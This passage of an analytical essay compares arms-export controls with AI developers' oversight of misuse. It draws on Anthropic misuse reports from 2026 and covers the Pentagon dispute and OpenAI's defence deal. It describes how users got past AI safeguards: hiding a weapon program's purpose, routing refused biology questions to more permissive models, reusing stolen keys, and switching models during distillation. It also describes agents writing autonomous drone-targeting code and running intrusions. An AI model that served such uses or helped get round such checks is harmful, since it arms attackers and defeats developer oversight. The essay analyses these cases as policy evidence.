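Anthropic disclosed that campaign in November 2025. Less than a year later, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), anyone could download software that did much the same job, and attackers of every kind were working this way.

### What a developer can see

An arms exporter can't see how a weapon is used after delivery. The UN experts on Libya arrived eight months after the Kargu-2's alleged autonomous attack and never established what the drones had done. A developer that sells hosted access to an AI agent can record requests, refuse some of them and close the account, so it should have much more control over how its product is used.

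Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 partly supports this. It describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons, or for related intelligence and purchasing. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group worked in the north, most of which the Houthis control, though Anthropic did not attribute the group to them. It was developing guided rockets and missiles and used Claude in place of software engineers. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Weapons inspectors very rarely learn of a failed test on the same day. But Anthropic's safeguards had blocked only some of the group's requests, partly because the group hid what the software was for.

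One of the Russian cases involves loitering munitions. From mid-May 2026 a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of expendable attack drones. They designed it so that the drones could choose targets, including people, and attack without an operator's approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. The report covers activity up to August, so the work lasted at most three and a half months before Anthropic closed the accounts. The company linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

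The other Russian case involved a purchasing manager who used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong for European-made goods. Manufacturers usually learn of such a route only when somebody finds their part in a wreck. In this case, the manager had asked Claude to draft briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European controls, so Anthropic had written evidence of the intention. But each request for a quotation or a list of suppliers looked ordinary by itself, and Anthropic calls this kind of misuse particularly hard to detect.

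A customer whose account is closed keeps the software they have already built. The Yemeni group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. A Chinese military researcher had used Claude to write a program that ranked air-defence sites and other targets, and later set its default scenario to Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the program to a model on a private network, probably an open-weight one, which Anthropic could not disable by banning the accounts.

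### Resold and stolen access

A banned user can often open another account. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request involving a grant application for research into mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and escape immunity. The request came through a platform that sold access to Anthropic's models to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them. The operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

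This platform had also used a service in which the provider keeps no record of what customers write. Many legitimate businesses want that for privacy, so a developer of hosted models does not always have logs to check. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biological abilities safely would require keeping some data and having evidence of who the user is.

When someone uses stolen access, the developer's records identify the victim of the theft rather than the attacker. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, using only access keys stolen from paying customers. Arms sellers face the same problem when a buyer passes weapons on, as apparently happened with the Harop found in Libya.

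Companies have evaded restrictions by country on a much larger scale. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban on Chinese customers to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world, because some Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had limited its sales to China in this way before. Yet Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, nine times the total it had reported for three other Chinese companies in February. Anthropic calls this the largest distillation campaign it has measured. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

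Refusing particular requests has worked better than refusing particular customers. One researcher outside the countries Anthropic serves still used its models for weeks to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which by Anthropic's estimate gave mainly clerical help. But such filters depend on a clear line between dangerous and harmless requests. Two other researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference, because the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison.

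All these cases come from Anthropic, which knows only about the misuse it caught and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Nobody outside the company can say how much it missed. Even so, it learned more about its customers' weapons work, and sooner, than the governments that sold Harpy or Harop seem to have done after delivery. This control is weaker when customers could use another model that works as well. Open-weight models are only about six months behind in hacking, so attackers in October 2026 could download something close to the best hosted models of the spring. Anyone able to pay for the chips could have used such a model to do much of what the banned accounts did.

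### Does access give people the ability?

Another reason to expect less harm from agents is that users need skill and organisation as well as access. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from technologies with many uses, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, were those that spread them through their whole economies, rather than those that invented them or dominated the newest industries. He argues that this took a broad base of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at training mechanical engineers and at using new machinery across many industries.

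*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies similar reasoning to AI. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades because organisations change slowly. They cite factories, which gained little from electric power until owners had rebuilt their layouts and changed how people worked, which took nearly forty years.

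Surveys from 2026 give this view some support. Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, unchanged from before. These surveys cover AI of every kind, so the figures for agents alone are presumably lower.

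*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) was the most direct test of whether access to AI gives novices a dangerous skill. In this randomised trial, 153 novices worked on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. The models made no significant difference, but only about one participant in twenty completed the whole set in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

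### Agents that bring the skill with them

The trial's results may not apply to newer agents, because it tested models that mostly gave advice, whereas these agents do much of the work themselves. The broadest evidence for this objection comes from Guru and colleagues, who rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study period and 56 percent in the second half. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The median user sought help with 16 attack techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-funded group a few years earlier.

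These figures have weaknesses. Anthropic's investigators included only accounts they had enough detail about, Claude graded users' skill from what they typed, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users were also still preparing attacks, and only 6.5 percent used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network.

In 2026, a French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. The same year, members of an extortion gang told agents what they wanted and often left the agents to make sense of the victims' systems. One member went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic writes that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators.

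That may understate how much these people knew. The activist built a custom scanning tool and found an undocumented flaw in widely used website software, though with Claude's help. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing students, and one had interned at a security company. The cases are good evidence that agents let one person with some skill do the work of a team, but weaker evidence about people with no skill at all.

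The limits of AI agents are clearer with weapons. Anthropic notes that the groups that developed weapons software already had hardware and the expertise to work with it. The Yemeni group's agents wrote code as a team of engineers would, but its rocket still seems to have failed. Agents may matter most for a group that can build an airframe but lacks programmers. The Houthis, for example, might gain software skill from an agent but would still lack Russia's factories.

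The disagreement between the two sides is partly about scale. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how quickly a technology changes a whole economy, which depends on millions of people and on firms with managers, regulators and old equipment. A hacker can start using a technology immediately without anyone's approval, so slow uptake by businesses is weak evidence about how quickly criminals will adopt it. It is much better evidence about armies, which are large organisations with the same reasons to change slowly. The Pentagon, for instance, took years to want a cheap drone that a small company could build for it.

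### Anthropic's promises from the Pentagon

Governments are also customers, and a developer's control over how they use a model depends heavily on where it runs. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version on platforms run by other companies. Anthropic permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

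These limits existed only on paper. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not see what officials typed, enforce the limits by technical means, or alter or shut down a model after supplying it. The arrangement was closer to an arms export with an end-user certificate than to ordinary hosted access.

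In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to serve without the restrictions.

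Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Its formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March.

Two courts have since ruled differently, under different laws. In August the district court set aside one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

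Part of the legal argument concerned how much control a seller keeps after delivery. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found no evidence that it could. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points seem right. Anthropic couldn't switch off a model it had delivered, but it could shape the next one. Israel had the same kind of control over China's Harpys, and the Pentagon, like China, was now the buyer that needed the upgrade.

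The dispute also shows how hard it is for a seller to check such promises. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation at issue, yet Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions about it as a reason for the designation. By contrast, an arms seller that asks what happened to a shipment risks little more than an evasive answer.

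### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as safer because the company keeps technical control. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the filters around it, and its security-cleared staff stay involved.

| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's terms |
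|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Platforms run by other companies or the Pentagon | Cloud only, with OpenAI's filters |
| What the developer can see | Nothing that officials type | Enough to check its limits, by its own account |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other lawful uses | Some restrictions | Allowed |

OpenAI therefore accepted a weaker promise in exchange for a better chance of enforcing it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that the public commitment made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stays close to existing Pentagon policy, which calls for human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the law and policy in force when it was signed, so a later change in either would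 not loosen it. OpenAI also added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans a few days after the deal.

OpenAI says that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. That is a good argument for drones that have to fly through jamming, which is why the makers of some drones in Ukraine have put the software aboard. It is weaker for a weapon like the basic Shahed, which needs only a set of coordinates before launch, because a cloud model could help choose them. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's filters would catch such a use, since the work is on classified networks.

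### Rivals who will sell

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns. He was largely right. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and reported that the terms allowed "lawful operational use". In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a Democratic critic of the deals, counted eight by including Oracle, and complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about limits in the contracts.

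American refusals to sell the Reaper had a similar result, because buyers turned to China and Turkey. Anthropic's refusal had even less effect on supply, since a rival signed the same day. But it did cause the Pentagon some difficulty. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that changing models is harder than changing ammunition suppliers. The refusal also made the terms of military AI contracts a matter of public debate, and OpenAI published part of its own contract in response.

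A seller has more power when nobody else offers the same thing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and withheld it from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos, although the government was still defending its ban in court. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

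Withholding Mythos seems to have kept it out of the wrong hands so far. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved a Mythos-class model or Fable, a related public model with stronger safeguards. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time. But those companies, which were suppliers and customers of the AI industry, offered many possible routes to the model, and Anthropic does not control their security.

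The export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone, showed how completely a government can use this kind of control. When the Commerce Department reopened Mythos to trusted partners, it listed the permitted organisations, and Reddie (2026) notes that the permission extended to their foreign employees. A weapons exporter names the permitted user in a certificate and then has to trust the buyer to honour it, whereas an AI developer can check the user's account against the list at every request and remove a name the next day. The order also left customers who had done nothing wrong without Fable for more than two weeks.

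Customers refused by the most careful developer can still go to a less careful one. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to distil the hacking abilities of Fable. Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, so Z.AI's staff switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, explicitly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The operator of the virus-research platform also sent refused questions elsewhere. American drone makers could do nothing about Chinese sales policy, but these AI developers are mostly in one country, share information about abusers and answer to the same regulators. A common minimum standard is therefore more practical among them than it was among sellers of armed drones, though it would not bind a company that publishes its model weights abroad.
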